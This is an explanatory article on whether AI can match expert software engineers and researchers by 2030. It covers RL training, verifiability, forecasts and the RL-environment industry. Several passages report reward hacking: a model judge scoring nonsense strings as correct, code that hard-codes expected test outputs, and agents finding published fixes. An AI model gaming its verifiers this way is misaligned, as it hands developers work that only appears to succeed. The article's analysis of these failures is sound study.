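# Whether AI can match expert software engineers and researchers by 2030, given the limits of training on work that is hard to check

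## What would count as an automated engineer or researcher, and why checking matters

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software and carry out parts of research projects. Forecasters disagree about whether such systems could take over from expert software engineers and AI researchers before the end of 2030. Much of the disagreement stems from how companies train the models. Training works best where a computer program can check the result, as it can for code that must pass a set of tests or a mathematics problem with a known answer. Expert engineers and researchers spend much of their time on other work, such as choosing a design, deciding which experiment to fund, or noticing that an analysis has left something out. This work takes a lot of effort to check, and sometimes nobody can tell for years whether it was done well.

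### How a model learns to do a task

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer adjusts a neural network until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Helen Toner observes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that this learning by imitation tends to bring a model towards human performance, whereas the next stage of training can in principle take it well past that level.

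That next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Given a mathematics problem, for example, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. The software then makes similar reasoning more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong. The developer repeats this over many problems. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first of the "reasoning models" built this way.

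The verifier is the program, person or judging model that assigns the score. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes using a test suite, a proof checker or an answer key. Toner explains that developers prize these rewards because the number of attempts a model gets is then limited by computing power rather than by how many the company can pay people to mark. Human grading also requires scarcer specialists as tasks get harder.

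A task is easy to check if someone can reliably tell, with little time or money, whether it has been done successfully. It is hard to check if that takes expert judgement, a long delay or great expense. This is different from whether the task has a definite answer, as two examples from Toner show. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, but anyone can quickly see whether it meets them.

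Model judges are attractive because they can score almost anything. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for an open-ended answer. Toner points out that people routinely assess work they could not do themselves, so a model might do the same. She can tell a good logo from an amateur one, for example, without being able to design either. But the judge's scores may not match what the developer cares about. When they don't, training encourages reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted. This can also happen when tests score code, since wrong code can pass a weak test suite.

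To train models at scale, companies build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces that each contain a task, the tools the model may use, and a verifier. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, regards verifiability as the best predictor of what AI can learn to do, because it determines how far a model can practise. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), he says the environment must allow a fresh start, permit many attempts, and give a reward. Jason Wei goes further in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, claiming that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiability has no agreed unit, so this "law" is better read as a rule of thumb.

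An agent is a model that can act over many steps, running a command, reading the result and then choosing what to do next. Software called a scaffold makes this possible by giving the model tools, memory, helper agents and a working procedure, without changing the model itself. Checking helps here too, because if a program can grade the answers, the scaffold can have the model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. OpenAI's o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark and scored 88%, though OpenAI did not disclose how it chose among them.

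### The milestones

Most forecasts of automated engineers and researchers concern work inside AI companies, because forecasters expect AI that can do AI research to speed up all later progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides this work into implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) and selecting them (having ideas, ranking them, and working out what the results imply). Research taste is skill at selecting experiments, and a researcher who has it wastes little effort or computing power ("compute").

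*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress whose first milestone is the "superhuman coder". To meet the forecast's definition, an AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its compute budget. Each agent must also finish the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers coding in any researcher's speciality but excludes coming up with research ideas and setting priorities.

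The *AI 2027* forecasters have since moved to a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes it as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for this was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) gives the exact test, which is that the AIs alone, using 5% of the compute, would be as productive as the human coders alone. Human engineers might still be well worth employing at that point, because the milestone requires only that losing them would hurt the company less than losing the AI.

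In the AI Futures Project model, a Superhuman AI Researcher must qualify as an Automated Coder and also have research taste. Using 1% of the company's compute, it must match the taste of a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best member. A company would prefer such an AI, used alone, to a team of top researchers working without AI. The 2025 definition also required the 30-fold speed and numbers, so the term now sets a lower bar than it did in *AI 2027*. A guess by Kokotajlo and Lifland about the superhuman coder shows how much taste matters. They guessed that writing code about a hundred times faster would speed up AI research only about fivefold, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to run next.

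Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses a different test in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He asks when an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. The test is very strict in allowing no human help, but it sets no standard for pace or originality. Clark thinks the field advances mostly by scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so even an uncreative system could improve itself, only more slowly.

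Writing in Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the research organisation METR, defines three levels of automation that help to place these milestones. A field reaches adequacy when AIs could make some headway in it without any people, parity when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed it up. The Automated Coder is parity for coding. Clark's system needs at least adequacy across all of AI research, and the Superhuman AI Researcher needs parity with an exceptionally good staff. Roughly from easiest to hardest, the milestones are the Automated Coder, the superhuman coder, Clark's successor-builder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. Clark's is the hardest to place, because a slow system that eventually trained a slightly better model might pass his test without coming near the superhuman coder's speed.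 Some forecasts extend to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would at least match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Cotra estimates that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She would count AI research as fully automated if firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering), sets the threshold at about 5%.

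Forecasters rarely observe the milestones directly, so they rely on indirect measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Greenblatt cautions that models fail mostly because some tasks are harder for them than others, and less because they fail at random on any one task. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic keeps its own version.

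### Who can check the work, and when

The company that trains a model can sometimes easily check a task that the model has no way to check while working on it. Greenblatt's Redwood Research post ranks tasks in three tiers on this basis.

The most favourable tasks are those the AI can check itself. In software, an example is writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program, where the AI can run the old and new versions and see where their outputs differ. In research, the AI might have to write a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification. It can then compare the results at small scale with those of a slow version it knows to be correct.

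In the middle tier, the trainer can check the work in a way the AI can't. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* gives the example of competition mathematics, where training relies on an answer key that the model won't have for new problems. A software equivalent is an old bug report whose fix came with tests. The trainer withholds the tests, and the model works from the report alone. It can write its own tests but can't be sure they check the same things. For research, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a task in which the model predicts the result of an experiment before it is run. With an experiment that someone has already run, the trainer can grade the prediction immediately.

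Tasks at the bottom are hard for anyone to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland's software example is secure, clean code that does what the supervising scientist intended. A test suite captures only part of that. In research, an example is deciding which of several compute-intensive experiments is most worth running. Running them all would show whether the choice was right, but the point of choosing is to avoid using that much compute.

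Greenblatt believes the drop from tasks the AI can check to tasks only the trainer can check is much larger than the drop from there to the bottom tier. He reasons that when the AI can check its own work, the company can train it on the task, and the AI can later write its own tests and keep revising against them for as long as the budget lasts, so one bad decision seldom ruins a project. This is his impression from trying to automate software and research projects, and he has not measured the two gaps. If he is right, a better way of scoring judgement in training would lift a task only into the middle tier, because the AI would still have no way to catch its own mistakes on the job.

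The need for new ideas is a separate difficulty. Greenblatt notes that software with many interacting processes or intricate core algorithms is hard to build by small corrections, even with good tests. He also thinks little present-day AI research falls in the top tier. It may take another expensive run, for instance, to find out whether changes to a full-scale training run did harm.

Tasks can also move between tiers. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 post about asking twelve models to reproduce one published experiment, describes early attempts so far from correct that a verifier could hardly have distinguished between them. Once models produced partial solutions, a list of 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. Some tasks may therefore look uncheckable only because the attempts are poor. The example is limited because the experiment was already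 published and its author could list what a correct version needed, whereas an open research question comes with no such list.

### The sceptical argument

The same post describes an argument researchers often make to one another, that model judges, human preferences and simulated research will not be enough because research taste has very long feedback loops and even peer review is a poor guide to which ideas will matter. The full argument has four premises.

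1. Recent gains in AI come largely from training on easy-to-check tasks.
2. Expert engineering and research depend on judgement that is hard to check.
3. Skill learned on easy-to-check tasks does not carry over enough to that judgement.
4. No substitute training signal will be good and plentiful enough by 2030.

The conclusion is that AI will not replace expert engineers and researchers by 2030.

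Where the recent gains came from is a historical question. Relevant evidence includes what companies disclose about their training and how progress on machine-scored tasks compares with progress on tasks that people judge. The argument also depends on reading "largely" in a strong sense. Greenblatt suspects that taste comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in the relevant domain, and that pretraining advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, judgement could keep improving without any new training signal, and the dispute would be about how fast it improves.

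The evidence on whether expert work depends on such judgement comes from AI's failures in real jobs. It includes whether maintainers accept AI-written code that passes its tests, and what human researchers still have to supply inside AI companies. The claim gives more reason to doubt that AI can automate research than coding, though Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that many coding tasks also lack a ready source of correct answers.

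Researchers can check whether skills carry over by training a model on mathematics and code, then trying it on other tasks. Toner already saw some spillover, such as a general habit of noticing an error and backtracking, but she stressed that nobody can predict how far it will go. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a similar view in the interview that *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises. He sees plenty of generalisation, but the need for verification is one of his remaining doubts.

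Testing substitute signals requires a different kind of experiment, in which developers train models against rubrics, model judges or records of human decisions, then ask experts whether the models' work has really improved. Forecasts are also needed, because a signal that works in principle may arrive too late for 2030 or cost too much to use widely.

Those who accept the argument hold the new-paradigm view, which is that matching experts will take a training method that does not yet exist. The opposing environments-and-scaffolding view is that custom RL environments and better scaffolds around current kinds of models will be enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a 55% chance that missing training environments would separate a superhuman coder from a superhuman researcher, a 30% chance that the gap would be a scientific problem that might need new methods, and a 15% chance that there would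 be little or no gap. They said the forecast relied heavily on intuition. Clark expects AI to build its own successor within the present paradigm. If that has not happened by the end of 2028, he will take it as a sign of a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix.

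## The argument that today's training cannot reach expert judgement

Reinforcement learning (RL) can strengthen a behaviour only if the model already shows it some of the time and the verifier rewards it. Sceptics argue that a new paradigm is needed because models seldom show expert judgement and verifiers seldom detect it when it appears.

### How scores change a model

In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of RL for language models, the model attempts the same task several times and the training software compares each attempt's score with the others. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two of them pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average score is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around their average, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The software subtracts the average from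 each score and divides by the standard deviation:

- each pass: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

It then makes every step of the two passing attempts more likely and every step of the six failures less likely, by amounts that depend on those numbers. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of groups, so it learns least from the tasks it is worst at.

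Developers have ways around this. In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel notes that RL often depends on ordering tasks so that they get harder as the model improves. Developers also use "mid-training", which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes as further pretraining on examples close to the desired behaviour, so that the model already succeeds sometimes when RL begins. Both methods need suitable material. Working code is plentiful, but much of what experts know has never been written down. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) call this tacit knowledge the current bottleneck.

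The calculation does not take into account why an attempt passed. Patel suspects that this explains how a model can excel at coding competitions and still leave foreseeable bugs throughout a codebase. A model can often pass by matching a problem to a familiar type of solution, and it rarely stops to think through the best approach. The quick method appears in more of the passing attempts, so RL reinforces it until it replaces the slower one. Patel worries that verifiable rewards will keep failing to single out good judgement even on longer tasks, but he has no experiment to show this.

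### How a faulty verifier leads to reward hacking

The argument so far assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. Now suppose that a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, and that the verifier accepts all the correct attempts but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 500 are correct and 9,500 are wrong. The verifier accepts 475 of the wrong ones, so only about half of the 975 rewarded attempts are correct. If it accepts 20% of the wrong attempts, 1,900 of them are rewarded alongside the 500 correct ones, and about a fifth of the rewarded attempts are correct.

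Random mistakes of this kind do limited harm. A correct attempt always passes and a wrong one passes one time in five, so over many attempts training still favours correct work. Mistakes that follow a pattern are much worse. If a test suite tries only a few inputs, a program that just contains the expected outputs will pass every time, while this model's honest attempts mostly fail. Once the model produces such a program by chance, training makes the trick more common, so reward hacking does not require any intention to cheat.

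In *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Karpathy described an extreme case to Patel. Developers were training a model to solve mathematics problems, using another model to judge its solutions, when the scores suddenly became almost perfect. The solutions began sensibly but then turned into strings such as "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but Karpathy thinks a judge with billions of parameters will always give high scores to some other nonsense. He estimated that training against a model judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

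The best reply is that better pretraining can make a mediocre verifier useful. By the same arithmetic, if the model's true success rate is 50% instead of 5%, a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong attempts gives 83% of its rewards to correct work. This works only if the model's wrong attempts do not become more persuasive as it improves, and there is a real risk that they will when the verifier is scoring an argument or a research plan. Besiroglu and his co-authors, whose company Mechanize builds RL environments, concede that present training on verifiable rewards is far from sufficient for open-ended work. They propose better environments within the same paradigm.

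### One score for a long piece of work

Even a perfect verifier may provide very little information. Karpathy compared reinforcement learning to "sucking supervision through a straw", because the model may work for a long time and receive only one number at the end. Training then reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. A person who had solved the same problem would review which parts of the work had helped.

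In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In pretraining, each token (a word or piece of a word) can teach the model at most about 16 bits. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the model can already partly predict what comes next. In RL, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning on a mathematics problem before it gets a single bit. Ord guesses that the longest tasks then used to test agents took about a million tokens.

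A pass or fail often carries less than one bit. If a model passes with probability p, Patel's formulas in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay give

- from seeing the correct answer, as in pretraining: −log₂ p bits
- from seeing only a pass or fail: at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

At a pass rate of 50%, the correct answer and the pass-or-fail result each provide one bit of information. At 1%, the correct answer provides 6.6 bits and the pass-or-fail result provides about 0.08.

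Ord expects this to make models less broadly capable. Pretraining covers everything people write about, so a bigger model used to improve at many tasks its developers had not targeted. RL tends to make a model much better at one task. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, for instance, practice at one game usually made it harder to learn another. If Ord is right, RL on code and mathematics will do little for a skill such as research taste unless developers train that skill too. He also lists reasons to give his argument less weight: his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, partial credit might raise them, and much of what pretraining teaches is of little use.

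*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives the strongest answer to Ord's reasoning, which its author at first accepted. RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, and sometimes brings strong gains in ten. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts word by word supplies far more bits per attempt, yet it works less well than RL. According to the post, the few bits in RL all concern success, while most of the extra bits in imitation concern the exact wording of the attempt, which hardly affects whether it succeeds, so they act as noise.

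The post accepts that RL can move a model only a short way from where pretraining left it. It also assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, which is in doubt for hard-to-check work. Its answer therefore considerably weakens Ord's argument when tasks have a good verifier, but it leaves open whether pretraining brings a model close enough to expert judgement and whether anyone can score that judgement correctly.

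### Weak generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), believes the most basic problem is that models generalise far worse than people. In a November 2025 discussion with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said he had seen models do well on very hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and when told about the second, bring back the first. He attributed this to companies designing RL environments with benchmarks in mind, which produces skills that do not carry over to other tasks. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

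Sutskever argues that evolution does not fully explain why people learn more efficiently than models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has emphasized that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, and Sutskever allows that they may owe this to an inherited ability in vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models do. He concludes that people have a better way of learning and that machines could have one too. He said he had ideas about what that way of learning was but could not discuss them.

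One proposal for improving RL is a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows something has gone wrong long before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make RL more efficient, but he thinks RL could reach the same results more slowly without them. The 2026 post on RL's efficiency reports that value functions have so far done worse than GRPO for language models.

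In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many. Larger models need less data, but Patel calculates that size alone cannot close this gap. In the standard formula for how models improve, the error includes one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grows. An infinitely large model would have none of the first kind of error, so it could have more of the second and still match a smaller model's performance, but this would reduce the data it needs only about tenfold.

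Sutskever's argument shows that a better way of learning exists, but not that AI needs it to do expert work. Patel himself points out that a company can train a model very wastefully on a common task and still profit, because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. The post on RL's efficiency suggests that pretraining does not generalise far either, and only seems to because it covers so much. On this view, a model could match experts if its training covered enough of what they do. Measurements of how far skill spreads from one field to another can help estimate how much coverage that would take. Patel doubts that software engineering work is common enough to cover in full, and says he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. He could win that bet even if AI reached the Automated Coder milestone, since people might still be useful alongside it.

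LeCun goes furthest, rejecting language models as a route to human-level intelligence, a position Alliancy reported he still held in September 2026. He favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and use that knowledge to plan. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in April 2026, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go was settled and that they would reach human-level general intelligence. Brockman has an obvious commercial interest in that answer. LeCun's claim also covers more than the milestones in AI research, where most of the work is text and code. Even if he is right about human-level intelligence in general, a language model could still automate much of an AI company's research.

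### Learning on the job

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once training ends. Whatever the model works out during a job stays in its context window, the text it can use at one time, and is lost when the session ends unless the scaffold saves notes. People keep learning as they work. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a junior researcher picks up a mentor's way of thinking from conversation and from looking at code, without anyone setting a verifiable reward for each lesson. Sutskever agreed that continual learning was important. He imagines releasing a system like an exceptionally bright 15-year-old who knows little but could learn any profession.

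SSI may be working on this. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* cited an investor as saying that the company was about to launch its first model. According to unnamed experts, the model could update its weights while reading a document. Sutskever had not commented, so this is weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman, who helped create the program that became Google Docs, explains why learning on the job matters in engineering. An engineer who finishes one piece of a large project also understands the whole a little better, and many small insights may eventually lead to a new design. If a separate agent does each piece and then loses its memory, those insights don't accumulate. Newman contrasts the first version of Google Docs, which took about one person-year, with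 Scalyr, a system for searching computer logs that took about 100. Three people built the first version of Google Docs by fixing problems as they arose. At Scalyr, Newman had to review a month's faults and find a single change that would prevent a whole class of them. He learned to do this through years of work on that system, and would not have learned it from small projects.

In 2026 Greenblatt set AI agents to work on two software projects that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years. He reported for Redwood Research that the agents seemed to have done 3 to 12 months of useful work, although their code was poor and they often chose the wrong priorities. Agents can evidently do months of work without learning the way an employee does, at least when the work is easy to check. The poor code and wrong priorities are what we would expect from Newman's account.

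AI research may depend less on very long projects than software engineering does. A reader who works on language models commented on Newman's essay that a typical research project takes three or four months and rarely more than nine. If so, the lack of continual learning might hold back automated engineers more than automated researchers. That lack might also be temporary. According to Patel, the companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how models can learn from less data. That plan fails only if the research itself requires the kind of learning models lack.

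### Noticing what is missing

Judgement also includes seeing what an analysis has left out. Suppose two methods of measuring how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal give different results, about one millisecond and about ten, and repeating the experiments confirms both. The shorter figure might actually be the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Researchers can test this explanation if an AI proposes it, but they have nothing to test if the AI reviews the analysis and finds no fault.

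This difficulty comes up in debates about whether AI could automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. When a model reviews a piece of research, a developer can reward it for each real flaw it finds but cannot penalize it for missing a flaw that nobody else has noticed. The model could therefore earn full marks and still overlook the most important problem. GRPO would not help, because it would compare one incomplete review with seven others.

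Developers could partly get round this by planting errors in good papers, or by using old papers whose mistakes later came to light, and counting how many the model misses. But this tests only for the kinds of error people already know how to find. A better reply is that human reviewers also overlook things, and no one certifies that a human-written paper is complete. An AI could replace the reviewers if it missed no more than they do. Every science has the same difficulty, so companies also have strong commercial reasons to work on it. The argument therefore does not rule out automating research, but it does mean that a company might not find out for a long time whether its automated researchers were overlooking more than the people they replaced.

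### Taste that improves with pretraining

Greenblatt has a simpler explanation of why judgement lags. He thinks taste mostly improves with pretraining, which advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. At that rate, taste would improve between October 2026 and the end of 2030 by as much as AI in general improves in one and a half to two years. Fields where companies do a lot of RL would be an exception.

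These are impressions from his own work, where the agents' poor taste is the biggest obstacle to automating small safety-research projects. He partly makes up for it by having them work far more thoroughly than a person would need to. At the current rate, he thinks AI is at least several years from matching the taste of top researchers. But he thinks much of today's progress comes from fairly unimaginative research, so very fast AIs with moderate taste could greatly speed up the field while people supplied the ideas.

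If taste does improve with pretraining, future gains in taste depend heavily on how much further pretraining can scale. Ord saw little progress in scaling it up after GPT-4, and Sutskever expects the supply of data to run out. A few months after Ord, Greenblatt expected a large increase in training compute in 2026, probably mostly for pretraining, and thought it might bring rapid gains in taste.

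### Impossible, or only late

On the arithmetic above, RL can never teach a skill if the model never shows it, or if the verifier passes good and bad attempts equally often. In other cases, the difficulties make training slower and more expensive, or the model learns an easier trick instead until someone improves the verifier. Most of the authors here give dates or expect progress to continue, which suggests they think expert judgement is possible but will come late.

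| Author and date | What they think is missing | When it might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, to Patel, October 2025 | A way for models to review their own work, among three to five or so major changes to training | About a decade, for agents that can work like an employee |
| Sutskever, to Patel, November 2025 | A method that generalises reliably | 5 to 20 years |
| Ord, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025 | More information from each attempt; names no new paradigm | No date |
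| Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026 | Learning from as little data as people need | No date |
| Newman, in Second Thoughts, autumn 2025 | Learning during a project, command of its details, and reflection on what is working | Early to late 2030s without a breakthrough |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, 2026 | Better taste, through pretraining or RL in the same field | Median of early 2031 for AI research parity |
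| LeCun | Systems that learn how the physical world behaves | No date |

Karpathy calls the remaining problems tractable. Sutskever believes current methods will "go some distance and then peter out", but the earliest date in his range is around the end of 2030. Neither estimate reflects the models released in 2026. Because of those models, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He still thinks judgement improves slowly, but he now expects that to hold AI research back less.

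Newman's dates are especially sensitive to recent progress. He calculated that a time horizon of about two hours would have to double about 16 times to reach 100 person-years. At seven months per doubling, that gives 2035, and he added a few years for reliability. Greenblatt puts the doubling time during 2025 at about three and a half months. At that pace, the 16 doublings would end around mid-2030, though only for a 50% success rate on tasks that a program can grade. Newman's point about judgement on large projects would still apply, but his calculation no longer clearly puts the milestone after 2030.

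The cost of training could delay AI that matches experts. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute while it works. Companies could afford such increases when they were spending little on RL, but he thinks further increases will soon become impractical. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate is based on limited data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

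Expecting full automation to come late does not mean ruling out expert-level AI sooner. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029.

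## The argument that custom training environments and scaffolding will be enough

Supporters of this view treat each skill that models lack as an engineering problem. A company identifies a valuable task that its models do badly, builds environments where they can practise it, and adds those environments to the next training run. It then releases the new model inside a scaffold, collects the failures users encounter, and turns them into new training tasks. This process doesn't require a new learning method, but someone has to build good environments for every important skill, including skills that experts find hard to describe.

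### Building an environment

Suppose a company wants its model to process refunds in a shop's customer-service application. The real application is a poor place to practise, because every attempt changes a real account that nobody can reset before the next try. A developer therefore writes a copy with its own database, which the model can safely break and software can quickly restore. The model gets the tools an employee would use, such as a browser or a set of commands.

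Next the builder writes the tasks, each with an instruction and a verifier. If the task is to issue a refund, the verifier can compare the final state of the database with the correct one. Will Brown, who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, describes such checks in a conference talk, *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026). He adds that a completed transaction does not show whether it was the right choice for the customer.

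The builder must also set the difficulty so that each group of attempts is likely to contain both passes and failures. In Barber and Denain's interview study for Epoch AI's newsletter, several people in the industry wanted the model to pass at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so builders sometimes check that another person can solve it without seeing the answer.

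One interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the model passes 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. As the model learns the easier tasks, it starts to pass some that it had always failed. Once it passes a task about 70% of the time, the developer might replace that task with a harder one. This partly answers the sceptics' point that RL cannot strengthen a skill the model never shows, provided the skill has easier versions that lead up to it.

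### The environment industry

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more. The 18 worked at environment start-ups, leading AI companies and "neolabs", which are newer model developers such as Cursor. They gave these prices:

- **One task:** usually $200 to $2,000. A very complex software engineering task might cost $20,000, but this is rare.
- **A simulated application:** about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Simpler website copies cost about $20,000, a figure Barber and Denain take from the research firm SemiAnalysis.
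- **Exclusive use:** four to five times the price of an environment that the builder can also sell to others.

The industry is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counted more than 35 companies set up to sell environments. Chetan Rane, who runs environment products at the data company Scale AI, said in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). In July, Bespoke Labs, which also builds environments, raised $40 million from backers who included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta insiders (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

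Barber and Denain's interviewees had two main complaints. The first was reward hacking. A model asked to fix an old bug may search for the published solution, or find it in a later version of the code that the task's builder forgot to remove. Interviewees still considered reward hacking a top concern, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said it took "many many iterations" to make a task robust.

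The second complaint was that quality falls as production grows. Builders can find experts fairly easily, but they struggle to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't just using language models to write the tasks. One researcher said that many website copies had so many bugs that they were useless. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* also describes rubrics that reward incorrect behaviour, and warns that developers can waste time and money on "RL slop".

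Brown proposes testing an environment by training a model in it. The builder runs a small training job, then reads what the model did to earn its rewards. Models used as judges can often detect, after the fact, hacks that would be obvious to a person, and the builder can use these examples to fix the task. This should catch a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. It is less likely to catch a design that looks sensible to every reviewer but will cause trouble two years later, and such errors matter most for expert work.

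### Mechanize's proposals

The start-up Mechanize gives the most detailed account of how training AI in custom environments could automate software engineering. It sells these environments to AI companies, so it benefits if they conclude that environments are what they lack.

*How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) proposes two stages for the company's programme. Developers first train a model on records of professionals doing the job, so that it succeeds often enough for RL to work. They then use RL in environments that reproduce more of the job's complexity. In 2025 many environments lacked basic office tools. For example, the standard connection to Slack did not let a model search messages. Most environments also could not support several agents working together.

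The three founders accept that RL tends to produce narrow skills, but they attribute this to the training data rather than the algorithms. They expect models trained in enough rich and varied environments to become able to learn from their successes and failures in real work. If so, learning on the job would emerge from current training methods, as the ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples emerged from pretraining. This is an argument by analogy, and they offer no experiment showing that RL will have the same effect.

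Models could need an enormous amount of practice. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) start from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take a person about six years of continuous work. Using a thousand times as much RL compute in the same way would require about 6,000 years of tasks. They round this to 10,000 years and compare it to the human effort behind Windows Server 2008.

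To find so many tasks, they suggest "replication training", in which a model must rebuild existing software from a detailed specification. The verifier checks whether the model's program behaves exactly like the original. The first targets could be small command-line tools, followed by websites, professional software and games. To succeed, a model would have to follow long instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep working when something looks only "good enough".

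Replication is among the tasks that Greenblatt considers most favourable to AI. A model trained on it learns persistence and precision better than it learns what to build. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests take a lot of engineering effort and that engineers rarely have to copy something exactly. They doubt that replication training will lead to full automation, and present it as a step towards some later paradigm.

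Erdil and colleagues also list parts of the job that they do not know how to grade well, such as serving a customer who cannot fully specify what they want, writing maintainable code, and avoiding "trapdoor decisions", which are hard to reverse. They write that without a way to grade such work, nobody can know whether an AI could be an independent engineer or would only save human engineers time.

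### Making judgement checkable

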